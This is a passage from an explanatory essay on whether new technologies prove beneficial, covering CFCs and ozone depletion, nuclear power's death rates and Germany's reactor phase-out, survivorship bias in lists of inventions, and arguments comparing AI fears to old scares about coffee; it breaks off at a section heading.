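Nobody gave an early warning about CFCs, as Henderson had about leaded petrol. CFCs are so stable that they hardly react with anything near the ground, which made them safe in a kitchen but also let them stay in the air for decades. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock used an extremely sensitive detector he had invented to find one of them, CFC-11, in the air over the Atlantic. The chemist Sherwood Rowland recalled in his Nobel lecture that the atmosphere held roughly as much CFC-11 as manufacturers had ever made.

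Rowland and his colleague Mario Molina asked where it would all go. In 1974 they proposed that the gases drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. The chlorine then attacks ozone, the form of oxygen that shields the ground from that light, in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second step unchanged and can react with more ozone, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

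The warning was right, but it was easy to doubt because the forecasts kept changing. As researchers refined the chemistry, the US National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of the eventual ozone loss from about 16 per cent in 1979 to 2 to 4 per cent in 1984. The United States and a few other countries had stopped using CFCs in most spray cans by 1980, but other uses kept growing. Then in 1985 Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had dropped by more than a third since the 1960s. Nobody had predicted a hole there. Molina and Rowland's reactions take place high in the stratosphere, while the Antarctic loss also depends on reactions on the surfaces of ice clouds that form lower down in the polar cold.

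The damage had begun much earlier. Guan, Santer and colleagues (2026), in *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s*, used a climate model to work out when today's satellites would have detected it, had they existed in 1950. They found that the loss would have been detectable in the upper stratosphere over the tropics from 1957 and in the lower stratosphere over Antarctica from 1976. The early loss came mostly from carbon tetrachloride, an industrial solvent in wide use before CFCs, which accounted for about 69 per cent of the ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine that people had added to the stratosphere by 1950. Midgley's CFCs became the main cause only later.

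### The Montreal Protocol and a world without it

In September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which at first required only that production of the main CFCs fall by half. Later amendments required a full phase-out, in 1996 for rich countries and 2010 for the rest, and a fund paid poorer countries' costs. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that runs the treaty, says countries have now phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances.

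Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) modelled a world without the Montreal Protocol, in which CFC production kept growing by 3 per cent a year. By 2020 the planet would have lost 17 per cent of its 1980 ozone, and by 2065 two-thirds. Summer sunlight in a city such as Washington would then have burned skin in about five minutes. This model overstates the treaty's benefit, because it assumes that production would have kept doubling every 23 years even as the sun became dangerous. Some governments and customers had already turned against spray cans without a treaty. A fairer comparison would be with a slower, patchier set of national bans. These would still have left far more chlorine in the air than the treaty did, because CFCs released in one country thin the ozone layer everywhere.

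Recovery is slow because the gases last so long. The UN's 2022 assessment projects that, if current policies stay in place, ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The next full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). Forecasts have tended to slip. The 2006 assessment projected that ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine would return to pre-1980 levels in 2049, according to the University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery*. By 2022 the projected date was 2066, 17 years later.

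Part of the delay comes from the treaty's exemption for chemicals that factories use up as ingredients for other products, which assumed that only 0.5 per cent would leak. *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) estimates the leakage at about 3.6 per cent and calculates that it could delay recovery outside the polar regions by seven years. The use of these chemicals as ingredients grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

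The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to the ozone layer's recovery. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992 (WMO, 2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes the 2026 hole's size to an unusually strong ring of polar winds and estimates that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been at their 2000 levels.

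The hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) that replaced CFCs spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, so countries agreed in Kigali in 2016 to cut them too. The original controls were worth adopting for the ozone layer alone, but CFCs also warm the planet, and IISD, a think tank that follows environmental treaties, cites an estimate that the controls will avert up to 1°C of warming by 2050.

### Three tallies

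An honest person who had added up the known gains and harms of each product at three dates would have reached quite different answers:

| Date | Leaded petrol | CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| 1930 | Stronger engines that use less fuel; fewer than 20 known deaths, all among workers; no grounds for a ban, according to a government committee | Refrigerators that do not poison or burn anyone; no known harm |
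| 1970 | Forty more years of the same gains; a warning from Patterson that most specialists doubt | Cheap refrigeration, air conditioning and spray cans; no known harm |
| Today | Gains that other fuels could mostly have supplied; perhaps 824 million lost IQ points in one country | Decades of safer cooling; thinner ozone until the 2060s, more skin cancer and some extra warming |

The record of CFCs as it stood in 1970 is the most troubling one for a presumption that new technologies are beneficial. In forty years of use, CFCs had produced large gains and no known victims, a better record than that of the car or almost any other invention, yet the ozone layer had probably been thinning for more than ten years.

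By today's count, leaded petrol did far more harm than good. CFCs are a closer case, because the coolants they replaced killed people and the treaty stopped the worst of the damage. CFCs may have done more good than harm, but only because governments ended their use. The skin cancers that the treaty prevented should not count as a benefit of CFCs, since CFCs would have caused them.

### Collingridge's dilemma

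In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and that by the time people see the need, change has become expensive and slow. A couple building a house can move the kitchen for free while it is still a drawing, but they will probably learn that it is in the wrong place only after cooking there for a winter.

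CFCs fit the part about knowledge almost perfectly but the part about control badly. Sydney Chapman published the first theory of how the ozone layer forms in 1930, the year Midgley demonstrated his new gas to chemists, and no instrument could then have detected CFCs in the open air. Even a very cautious regulator would have approved them. Yet countries agreed on a treaty thirteen years after the first warning, and the rich countries had stopped production nine years after that, even though CFCs were by then in refrigerators, car air conditioners, foam and electronics factories around the world. This was possible partly because a handful of large chemical companies made most of the supply and could sell the substitutes.

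Knowledge of the risks of leaded petrol came early. Henderson described the dilemma 55 years before Collingridge did, when sales had stopped and a ban would have caused little disruption. In its defence, the 1925 committee had no proof of harm at low doses, and *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures* confirms that convincing evidence of lost IQ arrived only in 1979. But the committee had asked for research that might have found it, and the government left that work to the company selling the product, so much of the ignorance was avoidable. Changing course later was slow, as Collingridge would expect, though Shanghai's one-year improvement suggests that the obstacle was more political than technical.

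Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that are easy to reverse if they prove harmful. But the harm from leaded petrol and CFCs continues long after a ban, because lead stays in bones and roadside soil and CFC-12 stays in the air for about a century.

### Skill and luck

The ozone layer is the best example of successful correction, but Crutzen's Nobel lecture, *My Life with O3, NOx and Other YZOxs* (1995), gives the strongest reason not to rely on it too much. An atom of bromine destroys far more ozone than an atom of chlorine, perhaps 60 times as much on current estimates. This is because chlorine is mostly locked up in harmless compounds until the ice clouds of the polar spring free large amounts of it, while bromine escapes from its compounds much more easily. Crutzen argued that if industry had built its coolants around bromine, there would have been a catastrophic ozone hole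 everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to explain it.

Bromine is scarcer, heavier and more expensive than chlorine, so refrigerator companies had good reasons to avoid it, and bromine compounds were used mainly in fire extinguishers. But those reasons had nothing to do with ozone, so it was luck that the companies chose the element less harmful to the ozone layer.

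Chance played a part in both cases. Lovelock measured CFCs out of curiosity and at first saw no danger in them. The British station in Antarctica had recorded ozone since the 1950s for general scientific reasons, and without those readings Farman could not have shown a decline. Patterson found widespread lead contamination because he was trying to date the Earth. American drivers would probably have burned leaded petrol for years longer if lead had not damaged catalytic converters.

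Skill explains most of what happened to CFCs after 1974. Molina and Rowland worked out the danger from first principles, before anyone had observed ozone loss. Governments signed a treaty while scientists were still arguing about the cause of the Antarctic ozone hole, and they could tighten its rules as evidence came in. They had time to do this because chlorine's effect on ozone is relatively mild. People also had plenty of time to act on leaded petrol but showed much less skill, so the same inventor's two products give very different evidence about how well harms get corrected.

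Detecting such harms depends less on luck than it used to. In 2018 scientists who monitor the atmosphere noticed that CFC-11 was declining more slowly than it should have been. They traced much of the excess CFC-11 to eastern China, and emissions fell soon afterwards. The monitoring network still has large gaps, especially in the global South. The Ozone Secretariat reported that members of the Montreal Protocol discussed adding stations in the global South when they met in Kigali in November 2026, but could not agree on the arrangements and put off a decision.

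## Nuclear power: harms feared and benefits forgone

Early assessments of leaded petrol and CFCs were too favourable because nobody had yet measured the worst harm. The opposite mistake is to overestimate a technology's harm, reject it, and never count what people lose by doing without it. Researchers have studied this possibility most closely for nuclear power. After a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan in March 2011, Germany shut eight of its seventeen reactors within months and closed the last three in April 2023. Much of the lost electricity was replaced by coal-fired power stations, which kill people even in years without accidents.

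### Deaths per unit of electricity

The world gets far more electricity from coal than from reactors, so coal would kill more people even if the two were equally dangerous per unit of electricity. Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* therefore compares deaths per terawatt-hour (TWh) of electricity produced. A terawatt-hour is about what 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year.

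| Source | Deaths per TWh | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 25 | Air pollution and accidents, European plants |
| Oil | 18 | The same |
| Gas | 3 | The same |
| Hydropower | 1.3 | Accidents, 1965–2021 |
| Wind | 0.04 | Accidents, 1990–2013 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 | Chernobyl and Fukushima, 1965–2021 |
| Solar | 0.02 | Accidents, 1990–2013 |

Powering a town of 150,000 people would cause about 25 deaths a year with coal and one every 33 years with nuclear power.

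Researchers calculated these death rates in different ways. Deaths from air pollution can't be counted directly, so the rates for coal, oil and gas come from a 2007 paper in *The Lancet* by Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson, who used models to estimate how many people die early from the pollution of European plants. Those plants have good filters, and later research suggests that air pollution is deadlier than scientists thought in 2007. Our World in Data estimates that the true global rates could be four to nine times higher, which would put coal at 93 to 224 deaths per TWh. The wind and solar rates are based on reported accidents, such as drownings at offshore wind farms. The nuclear rate is 433 deaths from Chernobyl plus 2,314 from Fukushima, divided by the 96,876 TWh that reactors produced between 1965 and 2021.

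The differences between the death rates of nuclear, wind and solar power are too small to be meaningful. Hydropower's rate comes almost entirely from the failure of the Banqiao dam in China in 1975, which killed about 171,000 people. Without it, the rate would be 0.04, about the same as for wind. Nuclear power may still have a comparable disaster, but a single accident would have to kill nearly 290,000 people to raise its rate to that of gas, and about 2.4 million to raise it to that of coal.

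### The range of estimates for Chernobyl

The figure of 433 for Chernobyl, where a Soviet reactor exploded in 1986, is at the low end of estimates. It includes 30 people who died from the blast or from acute radiation sickness, 19 who survived the sickness and died later, and several hundred later deaths among the public. In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and the governments of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine, projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among people with the highest doses. In 2006 a World Health Organization report added about 5,000 by including less contaminated parts of the three countries. That same year, Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues estimated 16,000 deaths across Europe by 2065, with a range from 6,700 to 38,000. Ian Fairlie and David Sumner, in a report for Green members of the European Parliament, estimated 30,000 to 60,000 deaths worldwide.

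| People covered | Eventual deaths | Nuclear deaths per TWh on that estimate |
|---|---|---|
| About 600,000 most exposed | up to 4,000 | 0.07 |
| Those and nearly 7 million others in the three countries | about 9,000 | 0.12 |
| Europe | about 16,000 | 0.19 |
| The world | 30,000 to 60,000 | 0.33 to 0.64 |

The totals rise mainly because each row adds people who received smaller doses. Even at the highest of these four estimates, nuclear power's death rate is about a fifth that of gas and a fortieth that of coal.

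### Whether tiny doses do proportional harm

All these projections use the *linear no-threshold model*, which assumes that the extra risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, down to zero. Scientists measure dose in sieverts, and most people receive two or three millisieverts (mSv, thousandths of a sievert) a year from rocks, air and space. A common estimate is that each sievert adds about 5 percentage points to a person's chance of dying from cancer. If 10,000 people receive 100 mSv each, the model gives 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 50 extra deaths. It also gives 50 if a million people receive 1 mSv each.

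Fairlie and Sumner reached their lower figure by the same calculation on a larger scale. Everyone's doses from Chernobyl add up to about 600,000 person-sieverts, and a 5 per cent risk of death per sievert gives 30,000 deaths. More than half of that total dose went to Europeans outside the Soviet Union, who on average received less than they get from natural radiation in a year. The UN's scientific committee on radiation declined to project deaths at such low doses because it considered the uncertainty unacceptable.

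The best evidence for the model comes from survivors of the atomic bombs, whose cancer risk rises in proportion to dose from about 100 mSv upwards. A 2023 study of about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States also found that deaths from solid cancers rose with dose, and the rise was at least as steep among workers who had received less than 100 mSv. But cells repair damaged DNA, and a dose spread over years seems to do less harm than the same dose received at once. A study that followed about 70,000 people in Kerala, India, where the sand is naturally radioactive, found no excess of cancer.

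Studies of people are unlikely to settle the question for very small doses. About 20 per cent of Americans die of solid cancers. On the linear model, 10 mSv would raise that to 20.05 per cent. Even if researchers knew the 20 per cent exactly, they would have to follow about 2.6 million exposed people until death before the increase was twice the size of the chance variation. At 100 mSv they would need only about 26,000. Smoking and diet also differ enough between groups to hide an increase of 0.05 percentage points.

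A 2020 analysis concluded that a threshold for radiation harm, if there is one, is no higher than 10 mSv. That is a fairly strong result for radiation workers, who may legally receive 50 mSv a year in the United States, but it doesn't settle much about Chernobyl. A threshold of 5 mSv would be consistent with the analysis and would still remove most of the projected deaths outside the Soviet Union. The totals in the tens of thousands are therefore possible but unproven. Multiplying a small risk by a very large population isn't enough reason to dismiss them, because coal's death rate is calculated the same way. For coal, however, researchers have observed the effects of dirty air at the concentrations people actually breathe.

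### The American regulator's reconsideration

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, to reconsider both the linear model and the rule that plants keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). The NRC's *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC’s Radiation Protection Framework*, published in the summer of 2026, keeps the linear model because the agency found no alternative with enough scientific support. It also rejects the idea of a dose below which regulators could assume no risk of cancer. But it would replace ALARA with set precautions that plants would have to take as doses rose towards the legal limits.

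The commission argues that plants, under threat of enforcement, had come to adopt any available way of reducing a dose, however small the reduction, although ALARA required only that doses be "as low as reasonably achievable". It adds that this may have done society more harm than the radiation would have, by holding back nuclear power. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that the agency was "just removing the ambiguity" (McDermott 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*).

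The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026) accuses the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of bending to political pressure while confirming the science behind the old rule. The proposal would keep the general dose limits, but plants could apply case by case for higher public dose limits, and workers could exceed the annual limit in some years if their doses over several years stayed low enough.

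The savings the commission could quantify are modest, about $10.5 million a year for industry and regulators combined. American road safety officials value a life at $11.3 million, so one extra death a year would outweigh those savings. The case for the change therefore depends on reactors that companies would build only under the new rule, and the commission gives no figure for those.

The rule was still a proposal in early September 2026. Public comment had closed on 31 August, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC holds public meeting for proposed rule eliminating ALARA*, and the American Institute of Physics reported that the final rules were due in November. The Energy Department had already dropped ALARA for the reactors it oversees.

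### Fukushima: the evacuation and the radiation

Japan's government has attributed one death to radiation from Fukushima, that of a plant worker who developed lung cancer. Officials linked nearly all the other deaths in the total of 2,314 to the evacuation and its aftermath. More than 150,000 people left their homes. Staff hurriedly moved frail patients out of hospitals and care homes, and other evacuees' health declined during years in temporary housing.

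The ratio of 2,313 to one overstates the difference. Some of the evacuees who died had lost their homes to the tsunami and would have had to move anyway. Nobody can identify which cancers come from low doses, so radiation may cause deaths that never appear in official counts. In 2012, John Ten Hoeve and Mark Jacobson used the linear model to estimate about 130 such deaths worldwide, with a range of 15 to 1,100. The evacuation also reduced people's exposure, which is partly why the radiation toll is low. But Ten Hoeve and Jacobson calculated that the evacuation prevented at most 245 radiation deaths, far fewer than the number officials link to it.

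In the first days nobody knew how much radiation would escape or that the wind would carry most of it out to sea, so the evacuation is easier to call a mistake in hindsight than it was at the time. Keeping people away for years from places with low doses is much harder to defend.

About 84 per cent of the deaths behind nuclear power's rate of 0.03 were therefore caused by the response to an accident. They should be counted, since there would have been no evacuation without the reactors. But better planning could prevent many such deaths even if reactors became no safer.

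### Deaths that nuclear power prevented

Kharecha and Hansen estimated in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (2013) that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution by 2009. They multiplied the electricity that reactors had produced since 1971 by the death rates of the fuels that would otherwise have produced it. *Life-saving case for nuclear*, by the industry's news service, World Nuclear News, reports an upper estimate of more than 7.5 million deaths prevented, and about 76,000 prevented each year between 2000 and 2009.

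The number of deaths nuclear power has prevented depends heavily on what would have been used instead. Reactors had produced roughly 65,000 TWh by 2009, so Kharecha and Hansen's estimate of 1.84 million deaths prevented works out at about 28 per TWh, roughly the rate for coal. If gas had replaced the reactors, the total at 3 deaths per TWh would be about 195,000. Their forecast of further deaths that nuclear power could prevent by mid-century runs from 420,000 if it replaces gas to about 7 million if it replaces coal. For the 1970s and 1980s, coal is a reasonable guess in most countries, though some would have used more gas or less electricity. The true number of deaths prevented so far is very likely in the hundreds of thousands at least, well above the 30,000 to 60,000 deaths that Fairlie and Sumner projected for Chernobyl.

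### What Germany's phase-out cost

Germany is a better test, because it closed working reactors for political reasons and researchers could see what replaced them. *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) estimates that the phase-out cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from early deaths caused by air pollution.

An earlier version, which Jarvis and colleagues released as a working paper in January 2020, explains the method and gives higher figures. They collected hourly data on German power stations from 2010 to 2017, during which ten reactors closed. They trained a machine-learning model to predict each plant's hourly output from demand, weather, fuel prices and other data, then used it to estimate output with and without the closures. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear output.

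They estimated that the extra pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. At $7.9 million a life, those deaths cost $8.7 billion. Higher running costs added $1.6 billion, and 36 million tonnes of carbon dioxide added $1.8 billion at $50 a tonne. Less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents were worth only about $0.2 billion, leaving a net cost of roughly $12 billion a year.

The number of deaths is the least certain part. When Jarvis and colleagues used readings from pollution monitors near the plants instead of reported emissions, the estimated cost of the deaths halved to $4.3 billion, which implies about 540 deaths a year. The climate cost is also open to dispute. The European Union caps total emissions from power stations, so extra emissions in Germany may have meant lower emissions elsewhere.

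Defenders of the phase-out say that it pushed Germany to build wind and solar power faster. When Jarvis and colleagues assumed that it added 30 TWh a year of renewable power by 2020, their estimate of its cost fell only to $10.4 billion. Kharecha and Sato (2019), in *Implications of energy and CO2 emission changes in Japan and Germany*, agree that record renewable output kept emissions from rising much in either country. They estimate that the two countries could have avoided about 28,000 deaths by 2017 if they had cut coal and gas instead of nuclear power.

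### Accidents, waste, weapons and cost

Jarvis and colleagues calculated that the phase-out would pay for itself as insurance only if Germany otherwise had a one-in-three chance of an accident on the scale of Fukushima between 2011 and 2032. Over those 21 years, the cost of $12 billion a year comes to about $250 billion, a third of the highest estimate of what Fukushima cost Japan, which is about $750 billion. They cite an estimate that the world has a 50 per cent chance of such an accident every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4 per cent of the world's reactors, so its share of that risk over 21 years would be at most 1 per cent.

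The lowest published cost, €3 billion a year, brings the break-even chance down to about one in ten, which is still about ten times too high. But this assumes that no accident could be worse than Fukushima. If the chance is 1 per cent, an accident would have to cost about €6.3 trillion, roughly one and a half times Germany's annual output, for the closures to pay for themselves. Even an accident upwind of a large city would have to be extraordinarily bad to cost that much. Somebody could reject this calculation and still want the closures as insurance, but the closures also cause hundreds of deaths a year.

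Waste is harder to include in such a calculation, because it stays dangerous for many thousands of years and economists usually count distant costs for less than present ones. At a discount rate of just 1 per cent a year, $1 trillion of damage in a thousand years counts as about $48 million today. Estimates that waste and accidents together cost €1 to €4 per megawatt-hour (a millionth of a TWh) are therefore a poor measure of what we owe people in the far future. But even when Jarvis and colleagues multiplied the figure by ten, the closures cost far more than they saved. The waste a reactor has already produced must also be stored even if the reactor closes early.

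The spread of weapons is a stronger objection to nuclear power in general, though a weak one to German reactors. The technology that makes reactor fuel can also make material for bombs, and India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In 2024 experts put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 at 5 per cent. If civil nuclear power accounts for a tenth of that, it adds half a percentage point to the risk. If the catastrophe killed 10 million people, that would mean 50,000 expected deaths, or about 2,400 a year, far fewer than the 76,000 a year that Kharecha and Hansen think reactors prevented. If it killed a billion, the figure would be about 240,000 a year, about three times their estimate. The tenth is only an illustration, and nobody has a good estimate of the real share.

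Cost is the most practical objection to building new reactors. Two that opened in Georgia in 2023 and 2024 were about seven years late and cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. If the same money would replace more coal when spent on wind and solar power, not building a reactor can save lives. This objection doesn't apply to the German reactors, which were already built and cost only about $10 per megawatt-hour to run.

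Finally, the low death rate may be a result of fear. Regulators and protesters demanded thick containment buildings, backup cooling and better training for operators, and after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania the American industry set up its own inspectors. Chernobyl's reactor had no containment building of the Western kind. The rate of 0.03 therefore comes from closely supervised reactors and cannot show that less supervision would be just as safe. Fear saved lives by making reactors safer, but it also meant fewer reactors, and more people died wherever coal took their place.

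In 2015 more than 81 per cent of Germans still supported the phase-out. Nearly nine years after the decision, Jarvis and colleagues called their working paper a first attempt to measure the phase-out's full effects. People can name the reactor that contaminated a town, but no family knows that a relative died because a reactor had closed, so officials face much less blame for deaths caused by closures. Refusing a technology also brings both harms and benefits, and either can be greater. If the United States had refused leaded petrol in 1925, drivers would have paid a little more for fuel and their children would have been spared most of the lead.

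## Which past technologies and warnings get counted

People built all five technologies examined so far, and most are still in use. Lists of past innovations are usually like this. Someone who wants to show that new technologies turn out well thinks of things the audience knows, such as cars, telephones and vaccines, and the audience knows them because they lasted.

*Survivorship bias* is the error of judging from the cases that lasted while leaving out those that failed or were stopped. The bad houses of 1750 fell down long ago, so a visitor to an old town might conclude that builders did better work then than they do now.

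### How far survival can distort a list

Suppose that half of new technologies do more good than harm. Suppose also that 90 per cent of the good ones stay in use, but only 30 per cent of the harmful ones do, because people withdraw or ban the rest. Out of 100 technologies, 45 good ones and 15 harmful ones would remain, so 75 per cent of those still in use would be good. Someone who looked only at these would give the next technology a three-in-four chance of turning out well, when the real chance is one in two.

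The size of the distortion depends on the ratio between the two survival rates, which is three in this example. Dividing the list's three-to-one odds by that ratio gives the true odds, which are even. Nobody has measured the rates for real technologies, so we cannot correct a real list this way. But the optimist's claim that societies correct harms implies that the ratio is well above one. The better a society is at removing harmful technologies, the less we can learn about a new one from those still in use. If people dropped every harmful technology, everything still in use would be beneficial, whether 90 per cent of inventions had been good at the start or only 10 per cent.

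Optimists can reply that people often drop harmful technologies before they spread, so the failures may be numerous but small. That is a fair defence of the claim that technology as a whole has been good. They can also reply that most lists omit thousands of modest inventions that nobody feared, such as the zip and the ballpoint pen, and that adding these would raise the share of successes. A complete list might therefore look better or worse than the usual one, depending partly on how much harm the missing failures did.

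### Four technologies that are usually missing

The West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors gave it to pregnant women for nausea. It caused severe malformations, most visibly missing or shortened limbs, in roughly 10,000 babies around the world, and Grünenthal withdrew it in November 1961. Thalidomide was a failure as first sold, but American regulators approved it in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy and in 2006 for a blood cancer, with strict controls to keep it away from pregnant women. Someone who counted only medicines in use today would therefore record it as a success. Someone who counted only American cases would miss almost all of the harm, because Frances Kelsey, the official reviewing the application in the United States, had refused to approve the drug without better evidence of safety.

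Asbestos was a much larger failure. Builders and shipyards used it for most of the twentieth century because it does not burn, and it must have prevented some deaths in fires. A British factory inspector warned about the dust in 1898, but the cancers it causes take decades to appear, and Britain banned the last type only in 1999. The World Health Organization estimates that exposure at work still kills more than 200,000 people a year. Someone listing successful materials in 1950 would probably have included asbestos. Mines still produce more than a million tonnes a year for countries that allow it.

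Biological weapons would add another harmful technology to the list. Japan spread plague, cholera and other diseases in China during the Second World War. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, and a treaty banning the weapons opened for signature in 1972. The Soviet Union signed it but secretly kept developing them. In 1979 an accidental release of anthrax from a Soviet military plant killed at least 66 people. Yet nearly all governments have now renounced these weapons by treaty, so their history also supports the view that societies can control dangerous technologies.

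Heritable genome editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way that later generations will inherit, cannot yet be classed as a gain or a harm. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first births in November 2018, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison the following year. Dozens of countries prohibit the practice, and nobody can judge its effects from the three children the public knows about. A tally of gains and harms can reasonably leave it out, but an estimate of what happens to new technologies has to include it, because people stop some of them before anyone learns their effects.

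### Technologies that people had reason to build

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace argued that people leave most possible technologies unbuilt, including valuable ones. Grace, who co-founded AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, wanted to rebut the idea that slowing a technology down is radical or hopeless. She lists valuable technologies that people seem to have held back for safety or ethical reasons, including fracking, gene drives, human cloning and the genetic modification of humans. She also cites vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. American regulators banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s.

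Grace describes the list as her guesses, and some entries may be there for other reasons. She wonders whether biological and chemical weapons are just not very useful. People can also be slow to develop something that nobody opposes. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, though bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

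AI Impacts has investigated three cases in more detail. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives these estimates of what people gave up:

| Technology | Estimated value | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering, such as spraying particles into the upper air to cool the planet | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the experiments |
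| Nuclear power in some countries | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year | Local opposition grew into national movements |
| Trials that deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers, for Covid-19 | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives | Ethics boards that approve medical research |

AI Impacts thinks all three technologies would have brought large benefits. Counting abandoned technologies therefore has a mixed effect on the case for optimism, whereas counting thalidomide and asbestos only weakens it. A complete list would include some decisions against a technology that saved lives and others that led to deaths, as Germany's reactor closures probably did.

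The figures are rough, though, and mostly cover benefits. The estimate for geoengineering assumes that it would work without serious side effects, which nobody knows. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* points out that opponents object to experiments partly because nobody has shown the method to be safe, but that nobody can show this without experiments. For vaccine trials, the essay mentions only "many thousands" of lives, which is much vaguer than the figure in the table.

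Its main objection is that the incentives to build these technologies may not have been strong. An earlier vaccine would have saved many lives, but a month's delay would not have cost Pfizer much because demand was not changing that fast. When a technology's benefits are spread thinly across the public, it may be missing only because nobody could make money from it. This weakens the three cases as evidence that people can resist strong incentives. They still show that useful things can go unbuilt, and a list of existing technologies would omit them whatever the reason.

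Unbuilt technologies also leave few records. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb yielding ten billion tonnes of TNT, some 670,000 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, and most people have never heard of it because nobody built it. Historians who find such a plan may not be able to tell whether people abandoned it because it was dangerous or because it would not have worked. AI Impacts lists airships as a case still to investigate. The *Hindenburg* fire of 1937 ended passenger airship flights, but aeroplanes would presumably have replaced airships anyway.

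### The argument from coffee

Optimists collect mistaken warnings as well as successful inventions. The Pessimists Archive, a project that gathers old scares about new things, made a podcast episode about coffee. Human Progress, a website about long-term improvements in living standards, published the transcript. In December 1675 Charles II of England proclaimed that coffee houses had produced "very evil and dangerous effects" and ordered them to close in January, but he withdrew the order before it took effect. Popular Science's *4 times drinking coffee was illegal* describes an earlier ban, in Mecca in 1511. An official named Kha'ir Beg pressed a group of scholars to agree that coffee harmed the body, intoxicated the mind and encouraged people to gather.

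Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, has compared fears about artificial intelligence to old fears about coffee. The comparison is popular, but one mistaken warning is no reason to think another is mistaken. Critics have tried to find a version of the argument that works.

People who cite coffee may mean that most technologies do not go wrong. Supporting that claim requires a count that includes the failures, and coffee is only one case. People also make the same argument about fears of overpopulation, which is not a technology, so they probably mean something broader, perhaps that predictions of the end of the world have always failed. Those predictions have always failed, but nobody predicted that coffee would end the world, and many people have correctly predicted smaller disasters, such as wars and epidemics.

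A more modest version of the argument uses coffee only to show that people can be alarmed and wrong. But this refutes only somebody who is completely certain of the danger, and few people are. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who worries about the technology, has made an argument of the same form using the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933 dismissed the hope of getting useful energy from atoms. Within a day, Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that an expert can be wrong to call something impossible. It does not make any other supposedly impossible thing more likely, because people have also been right about impossibilities such as perpetual motion.

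The coffee story might also remind us of a rule of thumb, that people often panic about nothing. Most of us can remember several examples, including the fears about violent video games, but also warnings that people ignored, such as those about tobacco and leaded petrol. The rule is useful only if false alarms are more common than ignored warnings, and nobody who tells the coffee story has shown that they are.

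The last possibility is that the mistaken warning about coffee is one small piece of evidence among many. How much it should change anyone's mind depends on how the speaker found it. A mistaken warning drawn at random from a complete list of warnings would be slight evidence that such warnings are often wrong. But a person who goes looking for a mistaken warning is bound to find one, so the coffee example is almost no evidence of this.

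Some defenders of the argument make a better case. They say that if people raise the same alarm about every new technology, hearing it should not increase anyone's estimate of the danger. Old people's complaints about the young are similarly uninformative if every generation makes them, however the young behave. This is correct, but the alarm should not reduce the estimate either, so we have to look at the reasons behind it. The premise is also doubtful, because some technologies, such as the zip, probably alarmed few people.

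Another defence is that we should distrust people who profit from the fear they spread, like a salesman who describes a lightning strike to sell a lightning rod. This is sensible advice about salesmen, but it does not apply to critics with nothing to sell, and it applies equally to companies that profit from reassuring people.

People are also likely to misremember the record, because a warning that people acted on can look false afterwards. Some people who dismiss climate change cite the ozone layer as a scare that came to nothing, but the damage was real, and the layer is slowly recovering only because governments acted. The Y2K problem is harder to classify. Programmers had stored years as two digits, so many computers might have confused 2000 with 1900. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. But many small businesses that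 had not prepared also had few problems, so the warning may have been partly right and partly exaggerated.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

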